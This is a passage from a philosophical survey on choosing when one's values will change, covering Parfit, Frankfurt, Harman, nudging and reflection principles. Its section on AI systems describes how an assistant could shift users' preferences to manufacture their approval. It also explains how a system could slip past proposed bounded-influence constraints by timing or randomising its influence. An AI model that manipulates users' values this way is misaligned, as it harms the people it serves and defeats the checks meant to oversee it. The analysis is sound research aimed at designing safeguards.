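Parfit thinks "I" and "now" deserve the same treatment, because someone deciding what to do is asking what *I* should do *now*. If a self-interested person refuses to give weight to other people's desires by saying, "Those desires are not mine," a present-aim theorist can refuse to give weight to later desires by saying, "Those desires are not mine now." If a reason can hold for one person and not for others, it can hold for that person at one time and not at others. If reasons must hold from every point of view, other people's desires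 count too, and the self-interest theory loses to morality.

Brink presents compensation as the traditional rationale for neutrality between times but not between people. Someone who puts up with a dental appointment later has healthy teeth themselves, whereas someone who suffers for a stranger's benefit gets nothing back. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, doubts that the self-interest theory needs a special argument here. Parfit gives pain a rational importance that he would not give to the smell of eucalyptus, and he offers no argument for that either.

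Compensation works well in the dentist example because the patient wants healthy teeth both before and after the visit. It is less clear whether compensation works for an intrinsic value change. If the person in the job example gives up a life they value for one they will come to value, whether the second life makes up for the loss depends on whether we judge it by their present or later values.

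Parfit develops this point with an example from Nagel. A young man values sex, spontaneity and frequent risks, but believes that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. Under the self-interest theory, he must give both sets of values equal weight. He should not sign a petition that might embarrass his conservative later self unless this weighing favours signing. Parfit thinks this is indefensible if the young man regards his values as convictions, since he would have to give equal weight to what he believes justified and what he believes worthless. Nagel himself allowed the young man to give his later values no weight, on the ground that his present values are valid for the future too. So even if reasons are timeless, a foreseen value may not supply one.

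Parfit argues that if the young man believed that a particular change of values would reflect better judgement than his present one, he would in effect have changed his mind already. A general doubt about his present judgement doesn't help the self-interest theory either, because if he should not assume that he is right *now*, he should not assume that *he* is right, and he would have to give weight to other people's values as well.

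The case for counting later desires is stronger when they are more like tastes. Shemmer discusses David Sobel's attempt to make room for such desires within the desire theory, using the principle that if people will later have a reason to get something, they now have a reason to help bring it about. Sobel argues that following this principle serves a person's own concerns, and that the person is the same throughout. Shemmer objects that this assumes future concerns are among those a person should serve now. A person's birthday in ten years will be their own, but that gives them no reason to celebrate it today. And if being the same person were enough, a childhood wish to be a fireman would give an adult a reason to join the fire brigade.

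### Wishes a person has dropped

Some past desires clearly give no reasons now, because they were conditional on lasting. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises probably wants this only if they still feel like it then. Parfit points out that other desires don't depend on lasting. After talking to a stranger on a train, he might strongly want her to succeed in life, although he knows he will soon stop thinking about her.

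In Parfit's main test case, his strongest desires for fifty years are that Venice be saved and that he be one of the people who save it, and he pays regularly into a fund. Then a new passion takes over and he stops caring about Venice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old desire had strength 8 for fifty years and the new one has strength 10 but will last only eight years. If strength and duration both count, the old desire outweighs the new one by 400 to 80. A self-interest theorist who is neutral about all times would have to call it irrational for Parfit to stop paying, even though he no longer wants to pay and never will again.

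The theorist might disregard desires that a person lost by changing their mind about what is worth wanting. But the young man in Nagel's case could disregard his future values on the same ground. This reply also doesn't cover desires lost in other ways. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, even if he later came to want something else. He lost the desire without coming to think any less of poetry, but he found it hard to believe that he still had a strong reason to write poems.

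These cases concern what a person has reason to do. Whether getting what one used to want is *good* for a person is a separate question, and philosophers who think that well-being consists in satisfied desires disagree about it. Dorsey (2013), in *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal*, describes someone who in 2010 wants to climb Everest in 2012, becomes averse to the idea in 2011, and is then forced to climb it. It would be odd to say that the climb benefits this person in 2012. According to Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, both Dorsey and Donald Bruckner hold that the benefit occurs at the time of the desire. On this view, the climb makes the person's life in 2010 go better. It can do so without changing the past, just as rain on Friday can make Monday's forecast correct without changing the past.

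Choo rejects the view with the example of Gary, who at 21 longs to live in Japan, loses all interest in his late twenties, and is posted there at 30. Gary never lives in Japan while wanting to, so Choo concludes that he doesn't benefit at all, and finds the same intuition in Bykvist's *The Moral Relevance of Past Preferences* (2003). Parfit was less sure about benefits than about reasons. He thought one could defend the claim that if a flood destroyed Venice after his death, his life would have gone less well because his work was in vain, but that one could also defend denying it.

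If Dorsey and Bruckner are right, Parfit's payments might make his earlier decades go better. But that supports continuing to pay only if he has a reason to improve a part of his life that is over. A self-interest theorist who is neutral about all times would say that he has one, while a present-aim theorist would say that he has one only if he now cares about it or reason requires him to care.

The distinction matters for future values too. Heathwood, in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, argues that a person's welfare can depend on their desires even if desires never themselves give reasons. On that view, the later self's 9 in the job example could matter as a measure of how good the new life would be for the person, even if the later values themselves give no reason to choose it. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, argues that how someone would have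 felt about a life they never led is irrelevant to what they prudentially ought to do. If so, the two open cells in the job table don't need to be filled in.

### Counting future values but not past ones

Many people would like to give weight to what they will value and none to what they have stopped valuing. They can't defend this by saying that the timing of a desire never matters, because then past desires would count too. Greene (2013) makes a similar point about experiences in *Rationality and Success*, arguing that the usual objections to favouring the near future also count against favouring the future over the past. But someone could agree that past pains matter as much as future ones and still think that past wishes no longer give reasons.

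A more promising defence is to count a desire only if the person has it when the thing desired comes about. Choo calls the corresponding view of well-being concurrentism. A person cannot now bring about an event in the past, so a desire they have dropped for good never qualifies. A future desire qualifies if it is satisfied while they have it. This single rule therefore treats past and future desires differently without mentioning past or future.

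The same rule excludes many present values. In Pettigrew's immigration example, the person's liberal values will be gone by the time the policy applies, so only the later, conservative ones would count. In the job example, the choice would depend on the 9 and the 6 that the future selves give to their own lives, and the present self's preference for staying would not count insofar as it concerned the time after the change.

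Sobel's reply to the fireman example has the same drawback. He suggests that a desire gives a reason only if it is for something at the time of desiring. Shemmer objects that this leaves out ordinary desires about the future, such as wanting to dance tonight. That example is not decisive, because a person who still wants to dance tonight will have a reason then, and by Sobel's principle that gives them a reason now. But the restriction does leave out any present desire about a time when the person will no longer have it.

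Someone who wants present values to count as well as future ones could justify each separately. Present values would count because they are the chooser's own view of what matters, and future values because they affect how well the person's later life will go. Past values would then fail on the first ground, and on the second too unless satisfying a dropped wish is a benefit. This position is consistent, but Dorsey has since raised a difficulty for people who expect their later selves to carry on their projects. Roughly, he argues that they owe the same cooperation to their past selves' projects. A person who hopes that their later self will keep paying to save Venice, even after losing interest, is asking for something they would refuse to do for their childhood self, who wanted to be a poet.

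## Endorsing a value now and approving of it later

A person who lets later values count need not count all of them. One natural restriction is to count only the values the person endorses. *Endorsement* means approving of having a value, which goes beyond having it, predicting it or putting up with it. For example, a smoker can have a craving, and know that it will return after lunch, without approving of it.

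A person can approve of a change in their values before or after it happens. Someone considering the job may already hope to become a person who enjoys that kind of work, or may dislike the prospect now and be pleased once they have changed. The main difficulty with advance approval is explaining why it should have authority over the desires it is about. Later approval is problematic because the choice itself may produce it.

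### Wanting to be moved by a desire

Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gave the best-known account of approval in advance. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke, and a second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some desire. Frankfurt calls the desire that actually moves a person to act their *will*. A person has a *second-order volition* when they want a particular desire to be their will.

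Frankfurt describes three drug addicts who have the same physical addiction and all take the drug. The unwilling addict craves the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. The wanton addict may have the same two desires but does not care which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it began to fade. Frankfurt thinks the unwilling addict has made the desire to refrain more truly his own, so the craving moves him like an outside force. Frankfurt's subject is free will, but his account also gives a test of endorsement, by which people endorse a desire if they want it to move them.

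Richard Jeffrey took up the idea within decision theory in his 1974 article *Preferences among Preferences*. In his theory, agents assign a desirability to any proposition they can consider. "I prefer smoking to abstaining" is itself a proposition, so a smoker can rank it against the alternatives. With invented numbers, a smoker's ranking might look like this:

| | Smokes | Abstains |
|---|---|---|
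| While preferring to smoke | 5 | 3 |
| While preferring to abstain | 2 | 7 |

The smoker is in the top row and prefers smoking to abstaining, by 5 to 3. But with the other preference they would abstain and get 7, so they would rather have that preference and would give up as much as 2 units for a treatment that produced it. All of this fits into one consistent utility function, but only because the preference matters apart from the act it leads to. If smoking were worth 5 and abstaining 3 in both rows, a preference for abstaining would lead to the worse act, and the smoker would have no reason to want it.

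This smoker differs from Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who wants to refrain even while the craving lasts. In Jeffrey's terms, that addict already prefers abstaining and takes the drug because he cannot stop himself.

Economists can also give the idea a weaker meaning. *Preference over preferences*, which builds on Frankfurt and Jeffrey, defines preferring a preference as preferring to behave as if one held it. A miser who wanted to be generous in this sense could succeed by giving money away, without becoming more generous at heart.

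### Why the higher-order desire should settle anything

In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson objected that second-order volitions are just more desires. If someone has a craving and also wishes to refrain, a further desire about which one to act on may be just another thing they happen to want, rather than an expression of their own view. People might be as indifferent to their second-order desires as the wanton addict is to first-order ones. Appealing to a third-order desire raises the same objection.

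Frankfurt had anticipated the regress and held that a person can end it by identifying decisively with a desire, which leaves no room for further questions at higher levels. Watson thought this arbitrary if it meant only refusing to ask further questions. He also argued that if commitment ends the regress, a person can commit directly to a course of action, so the higher-order desire is unnecessary.

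Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, follows Frankfurt's later attempts to answer. In 1988 Frankfurt compared the decision to stop with checking a sum. A person could go on checking forever, but stopping isn't arbitrary once the results agree and there is no reason to expect a different one. In 1992 he added the idea of *satisfaction*, a state in which a person's whole mind has no tendency to change its condition. David Velleman objected that identifying with some desires and disowning others resembles repression. His example was Freud's patient the "Rat Man", who loved and hated his father and, on Velleman's reading, fell ill because he tried to disown the hatred. Peeters concludes that identification is too strong a requirement for being a person and satisfaction too weak.

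Neither reply helps much with a foreseen change of values. Someone who adds up a column of figures expects to get the same total next year, but someone who expects their values to change expects a later check to give a different result. The appeal to satisfaction has the opposite problem, because a thorough enough change will leave anyone satisfied. The willing addict may have no tendency to change his condition, but that seems a poor reason for someone who doesn't take the drug to start.

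In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard tried to end the regress with something a person cannot give up. On her view, a desire gives someone a reason only if they can, on reflection, endorse acting on it. People decide this by appeal to their practical identities, the descriptions under which they value themselves, such as being a parent or a citizen. They can give up many of these identities, but without any they would have no reasons at all. Korsgaard argues that they must therefore value their own humanity, meaning the capacity to reflect and act for reasons, and that this commits them to valuing it in others.

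In the same volume, G. A. Cohen replied to Korsgaard with the example of a Mafioso who sincerely lives by a code of strength and honour. The man seems to endorse his life on reflection, and so seems to have reasons to do terrible things. Korsgaard accepted that his obligations are real in a sense, but thought that further reflection would lead him to reject the role. Her reply therefore depends on her argument that valuing oneself requires valuing humanity in general, which many philosophers doubt.

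Watson starts from values rather than desires. He defines a person's values as the principles and ends that they would, when calm and undeceived, say make up a good and defensible life. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet place no value on doing so, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. Someone deciding what to do usually first asks which action is most worth doing, and only then forms a view about which desires to act on. People can reject some of their values, but only by relying on others. This stops the regress, though it also means that anyone who approves of a value must do so on the basis of values they already hold.

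### Values that the person does not have yet

These accounts mainly concern desires that a person already has. Applied to a value that is still to come, they need some adjustment.

On Frankfurt's account, a person can have a second-order volition only if they already have the first-order desire, because they can't coherently want a desire to move them to act if they don't have it. (He allows a possible exception for someone who wants to be moved by whatever moves a person they admire.) Someone who lacks a value can still want to have it, but this may fall well short of endorsing it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug to understand them better. The doctor doesn't want to take the drug, and may arrange things so that he can't. The account could be extended to say that a person endorses a future value if they now want both to acquire it and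 to be moved by it once they have it. The doctor doesn't endorse the craving in this sense, because he doesn't want it to move him.

Jeffrey's model needs no change, because a present ranking can also cover future preferences. Approving of a value is different from approving of the option that brings it. In the job example, the present self scores taking the job at 4, with the new values included. Suppose this person would score the job at only 2 if their values stayed the same, because they would be doing work they didn't care about. They then approve of acquiring the new values if they take the job, but still prefer staying, which they score at 6. If they would instead score the job at 5 without the new values, the change of values would be one of their reasons against taking it.

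Under Korsgaard's test, someone who is not yet a parent can't appeal to being one, but can ask whether parenthood is compatible with the identities they already have and with valuing humanity. It usually will be, but so will remaining childless, so the test can exclude some futures without choosing among the rest. On Watson's account, people can judge a thing worth caring about before they care about it. He also notes that people can value having an appetite. Most would feel a loss if tasteless capsules fed them and ended their hunger for good. Similarly, someone who sees nothing in opera might think it would be good to love it.

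In each case the approval belongs to the present self, so a rule that counts it only as one more present wish is non-reflective. But a rule could also use present approval to decide whether the later self's values count. In the job example, the later self's 9 would count in full if the person now endorsed the new values, and not at all otherwise. That rule is reflective because, when the person endorses the new values, the option's score depends on how strongly the later self values it.

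### "I'll be glad I did it"

Many people ask how they will feel about a choice afterwards instead of whether they approve of it in advance. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, begins with a harmless case. One evening she was deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should. By "glad" she means preferring, all things considered, to have acted as one did, whether or not this feels pleasant.

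The same reasoning fails if the gladness will be unreasonable, as it could be if a drug led its taker to make disastrous choices and feel happy with them. It also fails if the gladness will rest on misleading evidence, as when an explorer comes home wrongly convinced of having made a great discovery. Harman sets these cases aside because the harder cases involve gladness that is both reasonable and well informed.

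In one of these, a fourteen-year-old considers having a child now. She knows that waiting would make her a better mother and leave her freer to finish her education. She also knows that if she has the child, she will love it and won't wish she had waited. Harman thinks this later preference would be reasonable, but that the girl should still wait.

Another case concerns the parents of a deaf baby who could have a cochlear implant. If they refuse it, they will probably come to love a happy deaf adult whose character deafness has shaped, and be glad that they refused. Harman thinks they should still choose the implant, because she holds that deafness closes off more than it offers. She grants that this is controversial, and many deaf advocates reject it. Her main conclusion depends only on the weaker claim that the parents are not required to prefer refusing. She also does not regard the later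 preference as sour grapes, and thinks deaf adults and their parents make no mistake in being glad of the lives they have.

Harman argues that a preference can be reasonable later without being reasonable now. The mother's preference is reasonable because she loves a particular child, and before conceiving she has no such child to love. Harman suggests that beliefs differ because they always aim at the truth, which doesn't change from day to day. What it is reasonable to prefer can change with the people one loves and with one's own character. She uses this point to argue against the principle that people should prefer now whatever they expect to reasonably prefer later.

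A simpler objection is that the fourteen-year-old will be glad whichever she does, since if she waits she will love the child she has later. She could use the same reasoning to conclude both that she should conceive now and that she should not, so it cannot always be sound. But this might suggest that both choices are reasonable, and Harman denies that conceiving now is. The girl also can't just pick the option that will make her gladder. In another of Harman's examples, that rule would favor a fifth child for Mary, a mother of four who can barely make ends meet and knows that another child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If she had the child, she would find the thought of its not existing unbearable, whereas she would feel only mild satisfaction at having prudently stopped at four.

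In the case of the evening with the paper, Harman treats the expected gladness as evidence that working on the paper is the better choice, since she will be glad of it because it is better. In general, she holds, expecting to be glad of an option is a reason to think it best unless something defeats that reason. Her partial list of defeaters includes unreasonable gladness, misleading evidence, attachment to someone, and being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

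The last of these matters most for changes of value. In one of Harman's examples, a person now quite likes being lazy and challenging authority, but would come back from the Army Reserves tougher and more respectful of authority, and would then value those traits. Harman admits that the inference looks better here than in the other cases, but she still rejects it.

### Approval that the choice itself produces

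The general fault in judging a choice by later approval is easiest to see with a pill whose only effect is to make people glad they took it. It makes them value having taken it for its own sake, without distorting their beliefs. Everyone who takes it approves afterwards, but their approval is no reason to take it.

Harman's restriction to reasonable gladness excludes the pill only if the new value is unreasonable. Someone who thinks that no intrinsic value can be irrational has to find another explanation. Treating approval as evidence supplies one. Evidence supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a person thinks it equally likely that an option is a good choice and that it is a bad one, and then learns that they would be glad of it. With invented probabilities for three options, this gives:

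| Option | Chance of gladness if it is a good choice | Chance of gladness if it is a bad choice | Chance that it is good, given gladness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working on the paper | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.82 |
| A job that reshapes one's values | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| The pill | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The pill's takers would be glad whether or not taking it was a good idea, so their gladness is no evidence that it was. Most real changes of value fall between this case and those in which later approval is strong evidence. If people who hate a new job usually leave within a month, the approval of those who stay may depend a good deal on what the job is like. But if nearly everyone adapts to nearly any job, their approval is weak evidence that taking it was a good idea.

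The philosopher Caspar Hare raised a simpler rule with Harman, that one can't justify an act by a fact that depends on performing it. This seems too strict. Harman will be glad that she worked on the paper only if she works on it, but her reasoning is still good. Reasoning from future gladness fails when one would be glad even if the choice were a bad one.

The calculation assumes that a choice can be good or bad by some standard other than the approval it leads to. That standard could come from present values or from a view of what makes a life go well. Someone who counts later satisfaction as good in itself does not need it as evidence, but then has to accept that the pill does its takers some good. The earlier accounts offer little help with approval that the choice itself produces. Frankfurt puts no limits on why people form second-order volitions, and he allows that someone else may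 have deliberately made the willing addict an addict. Watson comes closer to the problem when he notes that a desire can colour a person's judgement for as long as it lasts. He expects the person to regret this in a cool moment, but a permanent change may leave no such moment.

### Nudges that change the people they are for

Governments face the same problem when they try to steer people for their own good. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the word *nudge* for a way of presenting a choice that steers people without removing any options or making them costly, such as listing the healthy dishes first in a cafeteria. They consider a nudge legitimate if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, takes this to mean that people would accept the nudge afterwards if they had all the relevant evidence,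 unlimited time to think and no irrational habits of thought. The test depends on how people would answer, so nobody has to actually ask them. They would be judging the nudge as well as the choice it led to, so their answer can reflect a dislike of being nudged.

The idealised conditions also create difficulties. Suppose the government nudges someone to raise their monthly pension contribution from £140 to £200. Whether they would approve under those conditions depends on how heavily they discount the future, and on whether heavy discounting is one of the irrational habits that the test removes.

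L. A. Paul and Sunstein raised a more basic objection. The test depends on whether people approve of the nudge afterwards, and by then the nudge may have changed the values by which they judge it. In Pettigrew's version, a government nudges a man who prefers a child-free life into adopting. He comes to love the child and so is glad of the nudge. The nudge passes the test, although the government has steered him towards something he did not want, knowing that he would come to want it.

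Pettigrew thinks the obvious remedy, requiring approval both before and after the change in values, is still too weak. He uses a second case, adapted from Bykvist, to show why. The table has his numbers for both cases.

| | Value of the child-free life | Value of life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before or without adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before or without adopting | 120 | 128 |
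| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

The unhappy parent slightly prefers parenthood beforehand, would be glad to have adopted, and would mildly regret not adopting. Yet he will value his life at 12 if he adopts and at 120 if he doesn't. Pettigrew thinks he would do better to stay child-free and live with the regret. If Pettigrew is right, the case also counts against a principle that Harman left open, that people should do something if, whether or not they do it, they will reasonably prefer having done it.

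Pettigrew's substitute also assesses the choice at both dates, but each time it uses his weighted average of past, present and future values. Suppose the present self gets a weight of ¾ and the later self ¼. For the unhappy parent, adopting scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 and staying child-free scores 120, so the nudge fails. For the happy parent, adopting scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38 and staying child-free scores 12. After he adopts, parenthood still has the higher average as long as he gives his new self more weight than his old one, so the nudge passes.

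That second result is awkward because the happy parent was the example that made the original test look wrong. Pettigrew accepts it because he thinks people choose on behalf of all their selves. But his view also lets manufactured approval justify a choice if the approval is strong enough. With these numbers, the later self needs a weight of only slightly over 1/30 for adopting to come out ahead beforehand. Pettigrew lets people give no weight to values they find morally abhorrent, and less weight to later selves in whom they don't recognise themselves. Neither allowance depends on whether the nudger produced the values in order to pass the test.

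The verdicts also depend on the common scale, as in the job example. If we multiply both of the unhappy parent's later scores by ten, adopting scores 126 and the nudge passes the first half of the test. Governments would have to find out what weights people use. Pettigrew suggests relying on what people say and on the choices they and others have made, but he admits that many people have never settled on any weights.

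### AI systems that can influence what people want

An AI system that people use every day has many more opportunities to change their values than a menu does. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) models this situation formally. It starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent's actions move the world from state to state and a fixed reward function scores each step. It replaces the fixed function with a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ stands for a person's values at a given time. The AI's actions can change θ, and the same step can receive a different score under a different θ.

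When a person's values can change, it is unclear what it would mean for an AI to serve them. Suppose an AI will assist someone for ten days and has three options. Only one of them, cultivating a new taste, would change the person's values, and the change would come at the end of day one. The scores are invented and are given per day.

| What the system does | By the original values | By the new values |
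|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 2 |
| Help with existing projects | 7 | 3 |
| Cultivate a new taste | 1 | 9 |

Scoring all ten days by the original values favours helping over cultivating the taste, 70 to 10. Scoring them all by the values held at the end favours cultivating the taste, which gets 90, while helping still gets 70 because it leaves the values unchanged. Scoring each day by the values held on that day also favours the new taste, with 1 + 9 × 9 = 82. A system that looked only one day ahead would help, but only because the new taste brings no benefit until the second day.

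Current training methods resemble these choices in some respects. Kanwal and Tran (2026) write in *Constructive Alignment* that the 2024 analysis implies that methods that infer a person's goals from demonstrations favour early preferences, while training on human feedback favours later judgements of what the system did. Recommender systems favour immediate engagement. Carroll and colleagues argue that existing techniques may systematically give systems an incentive to influence people in questionable ways.

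They also propose a cautious criterion, which accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every reward function in the family. In the example, helping passes because it beats doing nothing by 7 to 5 under the original values and by 3 to 2 under the new ones. Cultivating the taste fails under the original values. The criterion makes each comparison within a single reward function, so it needs no common scale, and later approval of the pill would not be enough for it to pass. But the criterion can reject a policy because of values the person may never hold. If the new values scored helping at 1 instead of 3, only doing nothing would pass. Kanwal and Tran object that the criterion would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. They also think the model leaves out the different levels of people's preferences, from passing wants to lasting commitments.

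### Whether other constraints can stop manufactured approval

*Constructive Alignment* is their alternative. They treat influence on preferences as normal and unavoidable, and try to govern it. The system estimates a person's well-being over a whole trajectory, meaning the course of events together with the person's changing beliefs and preferences, and tries to increase it. Final preferences enter as a constraint on this effort. A trajectory is admissible only if

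D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where τ is the trajectory, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end, and D measures how far the person, judging by those preferences, would rather have had some readily available alternative. The number ε is the amount of dissatisfaction that the designers tolerate.

Taken alone, this constraint has the same fault as the pill. A system can satisfy it by giving people what they will endorse, or by changing θ_T until they endorse what they got. Kanwal and Tran's example of harmful influence is a recommender that shows ever shorter and more stimulating videos until its users lose the attention span for longer ones. By then, those users might well approve of their feed. So the other four constraints have to rule out this kind of influence.

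*Inner coherence* limits conflict between a person's levels of preference. It would count against a system that made someone crave videos they were ashamed of watching, but not against one that also removed the shame. If someone was already torn between two aims, erasing one would improve the score.

*Epistemic integrity* requires that the factual errors behind a person's preferences do not grow over time, which rules out winning approval through lies. But a person's intrinsic values can change without any false belief, and Kanwal and Tran say that the constraint does not cover moral disagreement.

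*Empowerment under uncertainty* requires the system to keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want. This discourages it from locking someone into a new way of life early on. However, the requirement weakens as the system grows more confident about what people want, and it can become more confident by making their wants simpler and more stable.

*Bounded influence* limits how far a system can shift a person's preferences from those expected under a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention. The distance between the two must stay below a fixed limit at every time, and the sum of the distances over the whole period must stay below a second limit. If these limits are tight enough, the system cannot change people's preferences enough to turn rejection into approval.

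The formulas still leave some gaps. Suppose a number from 0 to 1 represents a person's preferences, the baseline keeps it at 0.45, and the person approves of the trajectory if the number ends above 0.5. Raising the number to 0.55 for all 100 steps uses 10 units of the budget, but raising it only at the last step, when the system checks for approval, uses 0.1. A budget of 1 would prevent the first change but allow the second. To prevent the second, the limit at each step would have to be 0.05 or less.

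The constraint also compares average preferences. If a system were equally likely to push someone to 0.05 or to 0.85, the expected value would stay at 0.45 and the constraint would detect no influence. The system could then give the person whatever they had come to want, and get their approval either way. The constraint would detect this influence if it measured how far each possible trajectory departs from the baseline before taking any average.

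Kanwal and Tran present their framework as a starting point and leave the distance measure, the limits and the baseline to later work. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing preferences are part of the harm, as in addiction. To help such a person, a system must be allowed to change what they want, but the more change designers allow, the less the bound protects against approval that the system itself has produced.

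## Reflection principles for belief and for desire

Later approval of a choice is poor evidence for it when the choice itself produces the approval. On matters of fact, though, people often defer to what they expect to think later, and usually they have good reason to. Someone who will have read a contract by tomorrow, for example, would benefit from knowing today what they will think of it. Philosophers have stated this kind of deference as a principle about belief and have asked whether a similar principle holds for desire. If a principle for desire held without restriction, a person who foresaw wanting something would already have a reason to want it.

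### Van Fraassen's principle

Bas van Fraassen proposed the principle, which he called Reflection, in his 1984 paper *Belief and the Will*. Let P be a person's present credences and P₂ their credences at some later time. For any proposition h and any number p,

P(h | P₂(h) = p) = p

Under the reflection principle for belief, a person should now have credence p in h on the supposition that they will later have credence p in h. Despite its name, the principle is not a reflective rule, because it concerns beliefs and not whose values count. It follows from the principle that a person's present credence should equal the average of the credences they might later have, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Pettigrew notes that this average version also implies the first version if the later self will be certain of its own credences.

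The walker in the first section had a credence of 0.3 in rain and was about to hear a forecast. Suppose the walker thinks there is a 0.4 chance of a forecast of rain, which would raise the credence to 0.6, and a 0.6 chance of a dry forecast, which would lower it to 0.1. The expected later credence is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3, the same as the present one. The forecast will change the credence, but the walker can't expect it to go up on balance, because anyone who expected that would already have grounds for thinking rain more likely.

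The principle holds here because the walker expects to learn by *conditionalisation*. A person who conditionalises on learning evidence E gives h the credence they previously gave it on the supposition that E is true. The 0.6 and 0.1 are therefore the walker's present credences in rain given each forecast, and their weighted average must equal 0.3 by the laws of probability alone. If the walker found out now that their later credence will be 0.6, they could infer that the forecast will be for rain, so they should react as if they had already heard it.

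Other foreseen changes of belief don't come from conditionalising on evidence. Someone who knows what they had for lunch, and that they will have forgotten it in a year, shouldn't become unsure about it today. A person about to start drinking may expect to feel certain at midnight that they can drive home safely, but this is no reason to think that they can. In Pettigrew's example, someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms knows from experience that in ten minutes they will be confident that they are floating in outer space.

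Van Fraassen's original defence of the reflection principle relied partly on a betting argument. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in rain on Saturday and is certain that by tomorrow it will be 0.7. Today they will sell a bet that pays 100 if it rains for 50, which they think is a fair price. Tomorrow they will think 70 is fair and buy the bet back, losing 20 whatever the weather. But a bookmaker could use the same method to exploit someone who is about to be drugged, and nothing is wrong with that person's present credences.

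He also compared stating an opinion to making a promise. People can't sincerely promise something while announcing that their promises will be worthless, and he thought they can't stand behind their opinions while refusing to trust the ones they will form. Without relying on bets, van Fraassen (1995) generalised the principle and replied to critics, whose examples mostly resembled Ulysses and the sirens. In that paper, the commitment is to revise one's opinions in ways one now regards as rational. This makes the principle easier to defend, but someone can have that commitment and still foresee that a drug will stop them from living up to it.

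### When a later self deserves deference

An obvious repair is to limit the principle to later credences that are rational and that the person will reach by a rational process. Pettigrew thinks even this is too strong. Suppose the evidence about a possible stock market crash permits any credence from 0.44 to 0.47, and someone knows that over the next two hours they will drift from 0.45 to 0.46 without learning anything. They need not move to 0.46 now, because the later credence is no better informed than the present one. (This example will not persuade anyone who thinks that a body of evidence supports exactly one credence.)

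Pettigrew also adapts a case by Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec to show that copying a rational later credence can be the wrong response even when it is informative. Ten people with the same evidence judge a series of hypotheses. On each one, nine reach the right answer and one reaches the wrong answer. Nobody can predict who will be wrong, so each has a credence of 0.9 in their own answer. If one of them learns that another member, picked at random, agrees with them, their credence should rise to 1, because the person who is wrong has nobody who agrees with them. If the other member disagrees, it should fall to 0.5. The same would be true if the others were the person's own later selves.

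Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* that it makes no difference whether the later believer is oneself. He imagines a teletransporter that destroys a traveller and creates two exact duplicates in different cities. To work out what each duplicate should believe, we need to know its evidence, but not whether it is the same person as the traveller. He would replace van Fraassen's principle with a rule that one should defer to anyone one takes to be an expert. A later self often qualifies because it has seen more, but a friend might also qualify.

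### Desire Reflection

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, proposed a counterpart for desire, inspired by Edith Piaf's song "Non, je ne regrette rien". He suggested that rational people should not be able to foresee that they will regret their decisions. *Desire Reflection* makes this precise:

D₁(X) = E₁(D₂(X))

D₁(X) is how desirable the person now finds X, all things considered. D₂(X) is how desirable they will find it later, and E₁ is the average weighted by their present credences. Arntzenius takes no position on whether desirabilities at different times share a common scale. He requires only that the equation hold under some permissible choice of scales.

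The principle allows tastes to change, so someone can prefer bananas today and know that they will prefer oranges tomorrow. It rules out wanting a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning one will want an orange for that lunch. Arntzenius argues that a merchant could exploit such a person. If they would pay 10 cents today to switch Wednesday's drink from orange juice to coffee, and 10 cents tomorrow to switch it back, they end up with the original orange juice and 20 cents less. He admits that a person with foresight could refuse the first trade, but still finds something deeply worrying about the foreseen switch.

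Many of the people in earlier sections violate the principle in this unrestricted form. Strotz's discounter, who plans to wait for the larger reward but expects to want the smaller one by day 5, violates it. So does Pettigrew's liberal, who expects to come to favour the opposite immigration policy for the same date. Arntzenius's argument needs only *Weak Desire Reflection*, which forbids violations that result merely from conditionalising on evidence.

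He supports the weak principle with the example of a friend who starts with the same credences and utilities as you and then learns something. The friend can't tell you what it is but can advise you how to act, and you should take the advice. You should likewise trust a later self's assessment of your options if that self differs from you only in having learned more, because it is in the same position as the friend.

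### Newcomb's problem

Arntzenius used the weak principle to decide between two versions of expected utility theory. The formula in the first section weights each outcome by the agent's credence in a state "on the supposition that" they do an act, and theorists disagree about what that supposition involves. Kment describes the two main views in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. *Evidential decision theory* evaluates an option by its evidential connections to possible outcomes, while *causal decision theory* evaluates it by the agent's beliefs about its causal connections. The two theories usually agree, because acts are usually evidence for what they cause.

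They disagree about a puzzle named after the physicist William Newcomb. In Arntzenius's version, Mary can take box A alone or both A and B. Box B contains 1 dollar. A predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time has already put 10 dollars in A if he predicted that she would take only A, and nothing if he predicted both. Suppose Mary cares only about the money.

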